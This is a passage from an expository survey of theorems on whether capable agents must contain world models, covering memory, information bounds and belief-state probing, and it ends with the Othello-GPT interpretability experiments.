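Cifuentes also shows that for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternative sequences, such as a run of baskets or a run of misses, are enough. This requires much less of the agent, because the number of such goals grows exponentially with depth, while the number of all composite goals grows doubly exponentially. The error also shrinks faster, roughly as $\log n / n$.

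Cifuentes proves a stranger result about hidden states. Even if we blindfold the robot, so that every state looks the same to it, we can still recover $P$, provided that the goals refer to the real states. No goal has a deadline, so a robot that moves at random will sooner or later stand on the spot and throw as many times as it needs to, though it may never find out that it has achieved its goal. Moving at random is therefore an optimal way to carry out either branch. The robot needs knowledge only to decide its first turn, and the knowledge it needs is $P$.

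Cifuentes describes the result as somewhat counterintuitive and points out what could undo it. If the goals refer to what the agent observes, a blindfolded agent can be optimal while knowing nothing about its environment. If slowness carries a penalty, random movement may no longer be optimal, and the theorem might fail. (Aran Nayebi's theorems, which the next section covers, concern what an agent must remember when it can't see everything.)

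The blindfolded robot example clarifies what the original theorem requires. The theorem's goals are close to direct questions about $P$, each followed by a long task that may need no knowledge at all. An agent that answers these questions correctly must have the information in some form, but it may never use it for anything else.

### Models with gaps

No real agent is reliable at everything. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent without memory is not optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, at which it does worse. Small shortfalls compound when a step must be repeated. For example, an agent that gets through a step 99 per cent as often as an optimal agent has less than 1 per cent of the optimal agent's chance of getting through it 500 times in a row. This limits what the earlier bound can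 show about imperfect agents. In principle, any fixed failure rate below 1 yields an arbitrarily accurate model once $n$ is large enough, but an imperfect agent may not stay within a fixed failure rate as $n$ grows.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. They have the agent choose between two goals: exactly $r$ successes in $n$ trials, or exactly $r+1$. The larger number is more likely when $P$ is greater than $(r+1)/(n+1)$, so each choice by a good agent indicates whether $P$ is above or below that value. For transitions that pass, the error is at most a term that shrinks as $1/n$ plus a term that grows with the failure rate. In one experiment with $n = 100$, they guaranteed an error of at most 0.67 per cent, while the bound from Richens and colleagues was 5.31 per cent.

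However, the person running the test must already know the true transition probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or past data, so the test can't be used to explore an unknown environment. Lu and colleagues also prove that an observer can go wrong without such a check, because if an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy does well. For example, if a robot acts as if $P$ were 0.52, an observer who assumed it was competent would conclude that $P$ is 0.52.

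In a 625-cell maze, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and their agent found near-optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. Like the earlier agents, this one planned with an explicit model learned from limited experience.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, relax the premise in another way in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026). The agent has to do well only on most tasks, and the recovered model covers only the actions that a situation affords, meaning those likely to have their intended effect. For example, a robot hand can pick up a block next to it but not one across the room. Suppose an agent's chance of success is more than 0.1 below optimal on fewer than 5 per cent of tasks of depth 100. By their theorem, the chance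 that a recovered probability is wrong by more than about 0.105 is then less than 3 per cent. But the theorem assumes that failures on different tasks are independent, which is doubtful because an agent with a wrong estimate of one transition would tend to fail all the tasks that depend on it.

Their experiments test whether planning with partial models takes less computation. Here too, the researchers built in the planning, in the form of a search program that used a language model to predict the effects of actions. The program had to arrange three blocks on a table. When it considered every action, it never reached a reward within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first listed the actions possible in the situation, the program needed 2.75 simulations on average to reach one.

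### Six bits about sixty numbers

All these theorems require an agent that is good at many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find the goals in Richens and colleagues' proof unnatural. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, they ask how much we could learn about the environment from a policy that is optimal for a single ordinary reward.

They consider an environment with $n$ states (here $n$ no longer means depth) and $m$ actions, and assume that every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely at first. The reward depends only on the state and isn't the same in every state. Learning which deterministic, memoryless policy is optimal then gives us exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment.

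The proof counts policies. A policy picks one of $m$ actions in each of $n$ states, so there are $m^n$ policies. Almost every environment has exactly one optimal policy. Each policy is optimal in an equal share of environments, because swapping the labels on some of the actions turns an environment that suits one policy into an environment that suits another. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the environment down to one of $m^n$ equal regions, which gives $\log_2 m^n = n \log_2 m$ bits of information. The result is the same whichever reward the agent maximises, and whether it discounts future rewards, averages them or adds them up over a limited time.

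An environment the size of our ring, with six states and two actions, has 64 such policies, so the optimal one carries 6 bits. The environment has 12 combinations of state and action, each with six probabilities that add up to 1, which leaves 60 free numbers. Writing the probabilities to the nearest hundredth would take roughly 300 bits.

Six bits is also the most that six two-way choices can hold. An optimal policy for one reward is as informative as a policy of its size can be, but it is far too small to contain a full transition function. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem can contain one because they respond separately to each of a vast number of goals. The number of goals an agent can pursue therefore strongly affects how much of a model its policy must contain. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside an agent, and they leave nearly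 optimal policies to later work.

An older result counts bits of information about the present state, instead of about the dynamics. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure control by how much it reduces entropy, much as Conant and Ashby did. If $X$ is the state of the system and $C$ is the state of the controller, then in one step

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}} + I(X;C).$$

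The left side is the reduction in entropy by a controller that measures the system before it acts. $\Delta H_{\text{open}}$ is the largest reduction a controller could achieve blind, without measuring the system, and $I(X;C)$ is the mutual information, the number of bits the controller's state carries about the system's state. In a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd explain that a controller that measures first is essentially a blind controller with a better-informed starting point. It can therefore remove at most one extra bit of entropy for each bit it gathers.

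Their example is a system that is either 0 or 1 and a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, the entropy is one bit, and a blind controller can't reduce it. A controller that reads the state perfectly can flip every 1 to 0, which removes the whole bit. If its sensor is right only 90 per cent of the time, the controller has 0.53 bits of information about the state. The system ends up at 0 in 90 per cent of cases, and its entropy falls by 0.53 bits, exactly the limit.

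If we add an action that sets the system to 0 whatever its state, a blind controller can remove the whole bit of uncertainty, like the shut valve that counted as a model under the good regulator theorem. Touchette and Lloyd's bound avoids this problem because only what the controller achieves beyond the best blind action counts as evidence that it has information. In some chaotic systems, no blind action helps. If every available action at least doubles the uncertainty about the system's position, the controller needs at least one bit of information per step to hold the system in place.

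The bound applies to a single step and assumes that low entropy is the only aim. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to general convex cost functions. In both cases, the information is about the system's current state, so the bound supports the correlation claim for states but not for the transition function.

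### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

In reinforcement learning, a model-free method trains a policy without a separate predictor of the environment. Richens and colleagues conclude from their theorem that there is "no model-free path to general agents". They argue that any agent that learns to generalise to long tasks must also learn a world model, and that this removes a key motivation for model-free methods. In their discussion of limitations, they say they draw no conclusion about whether the agent uses the model to plan, or about what it knows in any deeper sense.

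The two statements are compatible if the first is about information. To do well on these goals, a policy has to depend on the transition probabilities, so the agent must get information about them somehow. Model-free training therefore doesn't avoid the difficulty of learning how the environment works, at least for agents this general. If a domain is too unpredictable to model, no training method or architecture can produce an agent with a performance guarantee on long goals there.

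However, "no model-free path" is too strong as a claim about methods, because the theorem doesn't rule out a model-free method that produces a general agent. Richens and colleagues present the theorem as a guarantee that we could extract a model from any sufficiently capable model-free agent, which would be pointless if no such agent could exist.

A variant of Agent A, which stored its moves in a table, shows that an agent can "contain" a model in a very weak sense. Suppose that for each transition, the variant stores a left or right turn for every one of the 50 values of $k$. The turns change from right to left at some $k$, and an observer can recover $P$ by dividing that $k$ by 50. But no part of the table stands for $P$. If we wanted the agent to behave as if the robot had become better at throwing, we would have to work out the new turns and write them into the table ourselves. So the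 correlation claim is true of this agent, but the structured-model claim is false.

Such tables become enormous as the number of goals grows, so a compact agent that can handle all the goals probably calculates its choices from something like $P$. I find this argument from size plausible, but the theorem doesn't supply it.

Richens and colleagues also suggest that a network's activations must encode the model, because the policy is a function of them. This is true only across many goals taken together. For any one goal, the activations need to determine only whether the agent turns left or right. The weights could hold everything that determines $P$ without $P$ appearing in the activations at any one moment, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a probe would find it.

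Interventions could settle whether an agent has more than this, but Richens and colleagues warn that such tests risk circular reasoning. In their view, requiring behaviour to change consistently after an edit already assumes that the agent has a causal model. The objection would be fair if researchers assumed the result of the edit. In practice they observe the result, and the test can fail, as it did for Agent A.

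The recovered model may also not show what causes what. Suppose a lamp and an indicator light always change together. The transition function can be the same whichever of them controls the other, so an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which does. The difference matters once someone cuts the wire between them. An earlier theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt shows that agents do need a causal model if they adapt to a wide enough range of changes in the environment itself.

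Even so, the theorem establishes more than the deflationary reading requires. The recovered probabilities approximate those of the real environment, and anyone can check them by experiment, whereas the beliefs an observer fits to a random policy need not be true.

Estimates of $P$ recovered this way are correct only if the agent is pursuing the goal we gave it. Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a goal from a policy and a model. Their own procedure infers a model from a policy and a goal. Because it takes the goal as known, it is hard to use for eliciting an AI's knowledge while the AI's goals are still in doubt. If a robot turned left in pursuit of a different goal, the procedure would give us a precise but wrong estimate of $P$.

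## What an agent's memory must contain

An observer who recovers $P$ from a robot's choices learns that the robot's policy depends on $P$, but not where or how the robot stores it. John Wentworth's selection-theorem programme aims to infer this kind of internal structure from the fact that evolution, training and markets all select for agents that perform well. Wentworth wants to work out what kind of data structure holds such an agent's goals or its model of the world, and how the parts connect.

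The best-known results of this type, the coherence theorems, fall short of that. They show that if an agent never picks a strategy that another strategy beats in every respect, an observer can represent the agent as maximising expected utility, but the agent itself may contain no utility function. Wentworth hopes that researchers can use better theorems to work out what to look for when they search a trained network for an unwanted agent with goals of its own. He thinks the main obstacle to dealing with such agents is that researchers have no reliable way to find them.

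Two theorems about memory come closer. An agent that acts on something it saw earlier must retain information, and the theorems establish what that information must include.

### Three readings and a price

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth's regulator receives data in two rounds. It first receives $X$, keeps some of the information in a memory $M$ and loses the rest. It then receives $Y$ and chooses an action using only $M$ and $Y$. $Y$ determines which problem the regulator has to solve, and the result depends on the state of the world, $S$, which the regulator never sees directly.

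Suppose a pump has an even chance of being faulty. An agent takes three readings with a meter that is right two-thirds of the time. Each "fault" reading doubles the odds of a fault and each "sound" reading halves them, so two "fault" readings and one "sound" reading give odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of 2/3. Later the agent learns the price of a new pump and must decide whether to replace the old one. A faulty pump will cause £100 of damage if it is not replaced, so the agent should replace it whenever the price is below £100 times the probability of a fault.

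| "Fault" readings | Probability of a fault | Price £20 | Price £50 | Price £80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/9 | keep | keep | keep |
| 1 | 1/3 | replace | keep | keep |
| 2 | 2/3 | replace | replace | keep |
| 3 | 8/9 | replace | replace | replace |

There are eight possible sequences of readings, and storing the sequence takes 2.98 bits on average. The order of the readings doesn't affect any decision, so the agent can store just the number of "fault" readings, which takes 1.92 bits. It needs all of this information if all three prices are possible, because each price separates two neighbouring rows of the table. For example, an agent that confused two "fault" readings with three would make the wrong decision at £80. The smallest memory that allows perfect decisions therefore has four values, one for each posterior.

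The general proof has the same two steps. If two sets of first-round data lead to the same posterior, the best response to every $Y$ is the same, so a minimal memory merges them. If they lead to different posteriors, the memory must distinguish them as long as the best actions differ for some $Y$. Wentworth calls the set of problems "sufficiently rich" when such a $Y$ exists for every pair of different posteriors. $M$ then corresponds one to one with the posterior.

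The conclusion depends on all of these conditions. If the price were always £50, one bit would be enough, since the agent would only need to know whether most readings were "fault". If the agent didn't need to save memory, it could keep all three readings and either compute the posterior later or decide directly from the readings. The theorem also requires perfect decisions, as Conant and Ashby's did.

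### Prediction as a series of bets

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the requirement of perfect play. The agent has a history of observations and actions. A test consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a possible outcome, such as opening the pump's casing and finding a crack. The agent bets on whether the outcome will occur, and succeeds if it bets correctly.

Let $p$ be the probability of the outcome given the history, and let the margin $m = |p - \tfrac{1}{2}|$ be its distance from an even chance. The better bet succeeds with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + m$ and the worse one with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} - m$. An agent that makes the worse bet with probability $w$ therefore gives up $2mw$. Dividing this by the best possible result gives the regret:

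$$\delta = \frac{2mw}{\tfrac{1}{2} + m} = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1 + 2m}.$$

If $m = 0.3$, the fraction is 0.75, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 makes the wrong bet about 7 per cent of the time. On a near toss-up with $m = 0.02$, the same regret would allow it to make the wrong bet 65 per cent of the time. Low regret therefore shows what an agent does when the evidence is clear, but very little about what it does in close calls. Nayebi requires regret to be low only on average across tests and histories, and allows the agent to choose at random.

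Suppose the agent's memory merges two histories that end with the same observation, so the agent has to bet the same way after both. In the first history, all three readings were "fault", and in the second, only the last one was. If the agent always bets on a fault, it makes the better bet after the first history. After the second, it succeeds a third of the time when it could have succeeded two-thirds of the time, which is a regret of 0.5. Its average regret over the two histories is 0.25, and any other way of betting gives a higher average.

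Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this. Draw a pair of histories and a test at random, and let $s$ be the chance that the memory merges the pair although the right bets are opposite, each by a margin of at least $\gamma$. The average regret is then at least

$$s \cdot \frac{2\gamma}{1 + 2\gamma}.$$

For the pump, $\gamma$ is 1/6 and the fraction is 0.25. With an average regret of 0.02, such mergers make up at most 8 per cent of the draws.

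However, the agent should bet on a fault after either two or three "fault" readings, so bets of this kind give it no reason to distinguish a probability of 2/3 from one of 8/9. Nayebi proves that this limit is general by constructing two environments with different probabilities but the same best bet on every test. To force an agent to track the probabilities, one has to offer it a choice between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the lotteries have chances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, an optimal agent prefers betting on the outcome to three of them when $p = 2/3$ and to four when $p = 8/9$, which gives estimates of 0.6 and 0.8. The pump prices in Wentworth's theorem likewise force the agent to track probabilities.

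Memory must therefore preserve the distinctions that the tasks test, and neither theorem requires any others. If no task depends on whether a human operator is near the pump, an agent could perform perfectly with no record of the operator in its memory. It could also keep a detailed record of the operator, unless using more memory is penalized. Good performance on a set of tasks is therefore not evidence for or against the agent remembering things that don't affect those tasks.

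### Scrambled labels

Agent A on the ring shows how little structure these results imply. If A sees its starting cell first and learns its goal only after the start is out of sight, it must remember the start, because each start requires different moves to reach a given goal. It can store a label for the start, then use the label and the goal to look up the moves in its table of 30 strings.

This version of A passes a test that the original failed. If the goal is cell 4 and we change the label for cell 2 to the label for cell 5, A moves down once instead of up twice, as an agent that had started in cell 5 should. The edit must work because the first round of data can affect the moves only through the memory. So a minimal memory satisfies a weak version of the structured-model claim, limited to the present state. But A still has no transition function to edit and doesn't compare outcomes.

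The labels can also be arbitrary. Agent A's table works just as well if cells 1 to 6 have the labels 4, 1, 6, 2, 5 and 3, although agent B's subtraction works only if its counter follows the order of the cells. If an agent monitors two pumps with three readings each, its memory needs 16 values, and any numbering from 1 to 16 will do. If the numbering is scrambled, no part of the memory represents just the first pump. To change the agent's estimate for that pump without changing its estimate for the other, we would need to know what each number stands for.

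Both theorems leave open how an agent encodes its memory. Wentworth notes this for the encoding of the posterior. Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishing regret and keep only the distinctions that the tests require, their memories agree "up to invertible recoding". This means that a dictionary can translate one memory into the other, though it may need an entry for every possible memory.

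Nayebi nevertheless describes features such as modular specialisation as "inevitable structural consequences of task competence". The theorem behind this shows that when tests fall into separate blocks, a good agent's memory preserves the distinctions needed for each block. The scrambled 16-value code preserves these distinctions for two pumps without any modules, so Nayebi's own term, "informational modularity", is more accurate.

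### The giant look-up table

Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* tries to formalize this question. Altair proposes running every policy in a class of environments, discarding those that perform badly, and looking for what the rest have in common. Ideally, a theorem would use a network's number of parameters, how long it ran and how well it performed to give the least agent structure it could have. Altair says this is not yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined "agent structure".

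The standard counterexample is a giant look-up table, like Agent A but larger, with one row for each sequence of observations. The number of rows grows exponentially with time, so Altair proposes capping the length of the policy's description. Another option is to add environments until the table lacks the rows it needs.

Alfred Harwood calculates how tight such a cap must be in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*. A table of $D$ inputs, each with its own output, has $2D$ different entries and takes at least $2D \log_2(2D)$ bits, even with the best compression. A program of a million bits therefore can't be a pure table if it gives the right output for more than about 31,400 such inputs. For a network with eight billion 16-bit parameters, the limit is about two billion inputs.

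Ruling out a pure table still leaves many other kinds of program. A program could reduce its input to the last digit and use a table for the rest, and one commenter pointed out that almost all real programs mix calculation with tables. Altair gives the example of mazes without loops, which an agent can always solve by keeping to the left-hand wall, a tiny rule that involves no model of the maze. On the ring, a cap on size would favour Agent B over Agent C, whose transition table and search procedure take up more room. Shutting a passage now and then wouldn't necessarily change this, because a slightly longer version of B could remember which passage was shut and go the other way round whenever the short route crossed it.

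By contrast, a limit on computing time alone favours lookup tables and rules of thumb over planning, because looking up a stored answer is faster than searching through possible futures. A limit on both size and time would favour whatever is compact and fast. In a varied enough world, that might be a model with a planner, but none of these results proves it.

Limits on computation also weaken the link to the posterior. Wentworth's theorem accounts for the bits an agent keeps but not the computation needed to produce them. If the first-round data were an encrypted message that revealed the state of the pump, the posterior would be certain, but an agent that couldn't break the cipher couldn't calculate it.

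Even an agent that really plans may not have separate parts for modeling the world and for planning. In the comments on Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Alex Flint considered an agent that uses gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce an error) both to model the world and to plan. Flint objected that one could merge the two processes.

### A model of what?

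The theorems also don't determine what the memory is a model of. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities. A model of the environment predicts observations from any actions the agent might take. A model of the agent predicts its actions from any observations it might receive. A joint model predicts only how this agent and this environment will actually interact.

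In their example, the environment has a hidden state that is either 0 or 1. One action resets the state at random and the other holds it fixed, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading. If the readings are right 80 per cent of the time, a reading of 1 after a reset makes state 1 80 per cent likely. A second 1 after a hold raises that to 94 per cent, and a third to 98.5 per cent. The agent could keep holding for ever, and each further 1 would raise the probability again, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many states.

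Suppose a simple controller now chooses the actions. After each reset it holds once or twice, then resets again. The joint model of this controller and its environment has only five states. A researcher who found those five states inside a system could use them to predict everything the system would see, but not what would happen if it held ten times in a row. Baltieri and colleagues therefore advise researchers to ask what an internal state is a state of before asking whether it is a belief.

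What an agent must remember also depends on the choice of tests. Nayebi's tests prescribe the actions, so an agent would have to keep track of the accumulating evidence to pass a test with ten holds in a row, but not necessarily to succeed at its usual work.

### Belief states in transformers

The theorems don't require memory to have a readable form, but experiments have found one in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer can use all the earlier text each time it predicts the next token (a word or symbol), so it doesn't have to compress the past into a minimal memory.

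The data come from hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and emit tokens. One example emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign probability 2/3 to the random bit coming next. If another 1 follows, that second 1 must have been the random bit, so the next token is certain to be 0. The *belief state* is the posterior over the hidden states after each token.

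Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. Using linear regression, Shai and colleagues found the same fractal in a two-dimensional plane within the network's 64-dimensional activations. It emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression no longer found the fractal, so the regression alone wasn't producing it.

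For that process, the belief and the next-token prediction carry the same information, but a second process has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. It emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether the first two differ. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs closely ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had kept distinctions that don't affect the next-token prediction but matter for later tokens. It kept them across its layers taken together, but not in the final layer, where only the next token matters.

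*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends this to large language models not trained on such data. The researchers gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers wrote a different belief into the activations at the last ten positions, the models' predictions changed to match it. Writing in an unrelated belief did not have that effect.

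Part of a high probe score reflects recent letters, since probes also scored well on most processes when the models read simplified sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. The models' predictions were typically about as good as those of a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Editing the belief also changes the prediction, because the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the belief. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

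The scrambled memory for two pumps had no separate part for each pump. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers form such separate parts. They trained small transformers on the output of agents that respond to each other, and found the beliefs about each agent in a separate part of the activations. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the one implied by the new belief, although this failed for some processes.

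Separate beliefs also need far fewer dimensions. For five agents in one of Ehrlich and colleagues' set-ups, they need 40, while a joint belief over every combination of states needs 59,048. Altair hopes a size limit will produce this kind of compactness, and here it does yield parts that one can edit. But this depends on what the network sees. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions, the beliefs became entangled, and the optimal belief needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. They also prove that one can describe any joint process as agents in a feedback loop, so finding such a description is no evidence that the data came from separate agents.

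*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that the geometry Llama 3.2 uses to represent the mean and spread of a series of random numbers may be too complex for the standard linear picture. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory behind these experiments doesn't predict what a network will do in belief states that never came up in training. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter test than a probe. The states that researchers identify must reproduce the process's transitions on new data, editing them must have the specific effects predicted, and the results must beat those from an untrained transformer.

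### What the selection argument gets

A selection theorem must prove the structured-model claim, that the model has parts researchers can find and edit, to help researchers know what to look for inside a network. To reveal an unwanted agent, it must also prove the planning claim.

Good performance alone implies the correlation claim, that the memory must carry the information the tasks test. If the memory is also as small as possible, the argument shows that it contains a state we can replace as a whole, but not that it contains a transition function or a planner. The theorems don't prove that beliefs will be separate and readable, as they are in transformers. That finding is evidence about how transformers learn, and may not hold for other systems or for beliefs about anything as complicated as a person.

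The conclusion that the argument does support still holds on the deflationary reading, where having a model means only fitting a useful description. Whether a memory merges two histories is a fact about the system, however anyone describes it. But if the deflationary reading were right, the programme would lose its purpose, because there would be no particular structure for researchers to find.

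## Finding a structured model inside a trained network

No theorem so far guarantees that a network keeps its information about the world in a form that people can find and edit, so researchers have to look inside particular networks. They usually train a probe to read some fact from the network's activations, check that the probe isn't computing the fact itself, and then edit the activations to see whether the network behaves as if the fact had changed. The first two steps can support only the correlation claim, while the third can support the structured-model claim, but only for the part of the world that the edit concerns.

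### Checking the probe

A powerful probe can compute a fact that the network never computed. For example, anyone who knows the rules of a board game can reconstruct the board from a list of moves. A large enough probe could learn to do this too, even if the network's activations encoded only the moves.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own ability to learn the task as well as on what the network encodes. To measure that ability, they use a *control task*, which keeps the network and the probe but replaces the real labels with random ones. If the real task is to name each word's part of speech, the control task might label "cat" a verb wherever it occurs. The network had no reason to learn these random labels, so any success should be due to the probe. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy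 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property and low selectivity as inconclusive.

Comparing a probe's accuracy on real and random labels isn't foolproof. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored about 94 per cent on real parts of speech and 74 per cent on random ones. That made it look unselective, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether the probe alone explains success on random labels. A network's activations record which word it is reading, which makes even an arbitrary label for that word easier to look up.

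A good control also has to rule out the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all 50 probes beat the control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

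Another check is to train the same probe on an untrained network. This leaves the probe as powerful as before but removes everything the network has learned.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known example involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

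In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its only input was the list of squares played so far, such as A4 or H6, and its task was to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the board, the colours or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Another copy, trained without any games that opened on C5 (a quarter of all possible games), had an error rate of 0.02 per cent, so the network hadn't just memorised games.

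Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than the error of about 27 per cent on an untrained network. When the probe was a small neural network, its error fell to 1.7 per cent in the best layer of Othello-GPT but stayed at about 26 per cent on the untrained network. The probe therefore couldn't compute the board from the moves on its own, so training must have made the board easier to decode from the activations.

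In the editing experiment, they changed the disc on one square, for example from white to black. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the altered board, then let the network predict the next move. If the altered board had $N$ legal moves, they compared these with the network's top $N$ predictions and counted every wrong inclusion and omission. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per board with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

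This supports the claim that the network has a structured model of the board's present state. The network can't have learned its responses to the impossible boards from examples. The probe had learned only what was on each square, not which moves are legal, so the network itself had to compute the new moves. With Agent A on the ring, by contrast, we could get the right behaviour only by working it out ourselves and writing it in.

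Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, whereas a linear probe for colours reached only 75 per cent. Converting "mine" to "black" depends on whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine the two facts in the way required. The earlier non-linear probe had been making that conversion.

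The edits also became simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations to turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, which left 0.10 errors per board. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors per board, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy. The models had also learned similar features of the board, so the original result wasn't specific to one network.

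However, a probe may recover the board from a network that doesn't use it to make predictions. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a linear representation of the board even in a single-layer network, but only deeper networks used it to make their predictions. Probing alone would not have revealed this difference.

### A board put together from local rules

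The edits show that the board affects the network's predictions, but they don't show how the network computes the board or that every prediction depends on it.

Nanda and colleagues expected the network to compute the board state before the legal moves. From about move 30, however, it often computed all the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be good enough. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors on average, which suggests that the network uses both this representation and a shortcut.

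Researchers have since found that many individual neurons follow simple rules about a few squares. One neuron in an early layer activates when A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are both occupied, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on whose discs were on those squares, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. Different neurons handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

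*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. In one later layer, these trees accurately described 913 of 2,048 neurons. When Singh and colleagues replaced rule-based neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but its performance dropped sharply when they deleted those neurons instead.

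Singh and colleagues also deleted only the neurons for one pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8 per cent where another pattern did. The neurons do what their rules describe, but in most positions something else keeps the move's probability up. Singh and colleagues accept that they have explained only part of the network. They cite Maar's 2025 work on circuits that carry captures forward from one move to the next and don't follow such rules.

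For the structured-model claim, a collection of local rules counts as a world model as long as edits to the board it computes have the right effects. The local rules matter more if we want to edit the game itself, for example to make the network play a variant without diagonal captures. If the network had one general rule for captures, we could change that rule once. With thousands of local rules, we would have to find and change every neuron that deals with a diagonal, much as we had to rewrite nine separate strings in Agent A's table when a passage closed.

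### Where things are and how they change

Richens and colleagues use a definition of a world model that requires a transition function. The board representation inside Othello-GPT isn't a world model by that definition, because it represents only the present state.

One feature of Othello-GPT comes closer to representing dynamics. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read which discs the last move had flipped. When they subtracted this signal for one disc, the network's predictions moved closer to those for a board on which that disc hadn't flipped, with 0.49 errors against 1.69 without the edit. But the feature records a change that has already happened. Neither group tested whether the network represents the effects of a move that hasn't been made.

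The main editing experiments also stop at the next prediction, so they don't show whether an altered board would develop correctly over several moves. Agent B updates its counter after every step, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't update a finished board once for every move in a long game. It has to recompute the board from the list of moves at each turn. It can therefore represent the current board well without containing a general rule for getting from one board to the next.

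In a planning task, knowing the dynamics includes knowing which actions are possible. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) points out that a language model trained only on valid plans may not have learned to recognise an invalid action or to track the facts that make it invalid. The paper therefore uses linear probes to look for those facts and also tests the probabilities the model gives to valid and invalid actions.

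### Directions through Manhattan

Legal moves alone are poor evidence that a network is tracking anything. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, in which players drop discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are rarely full.

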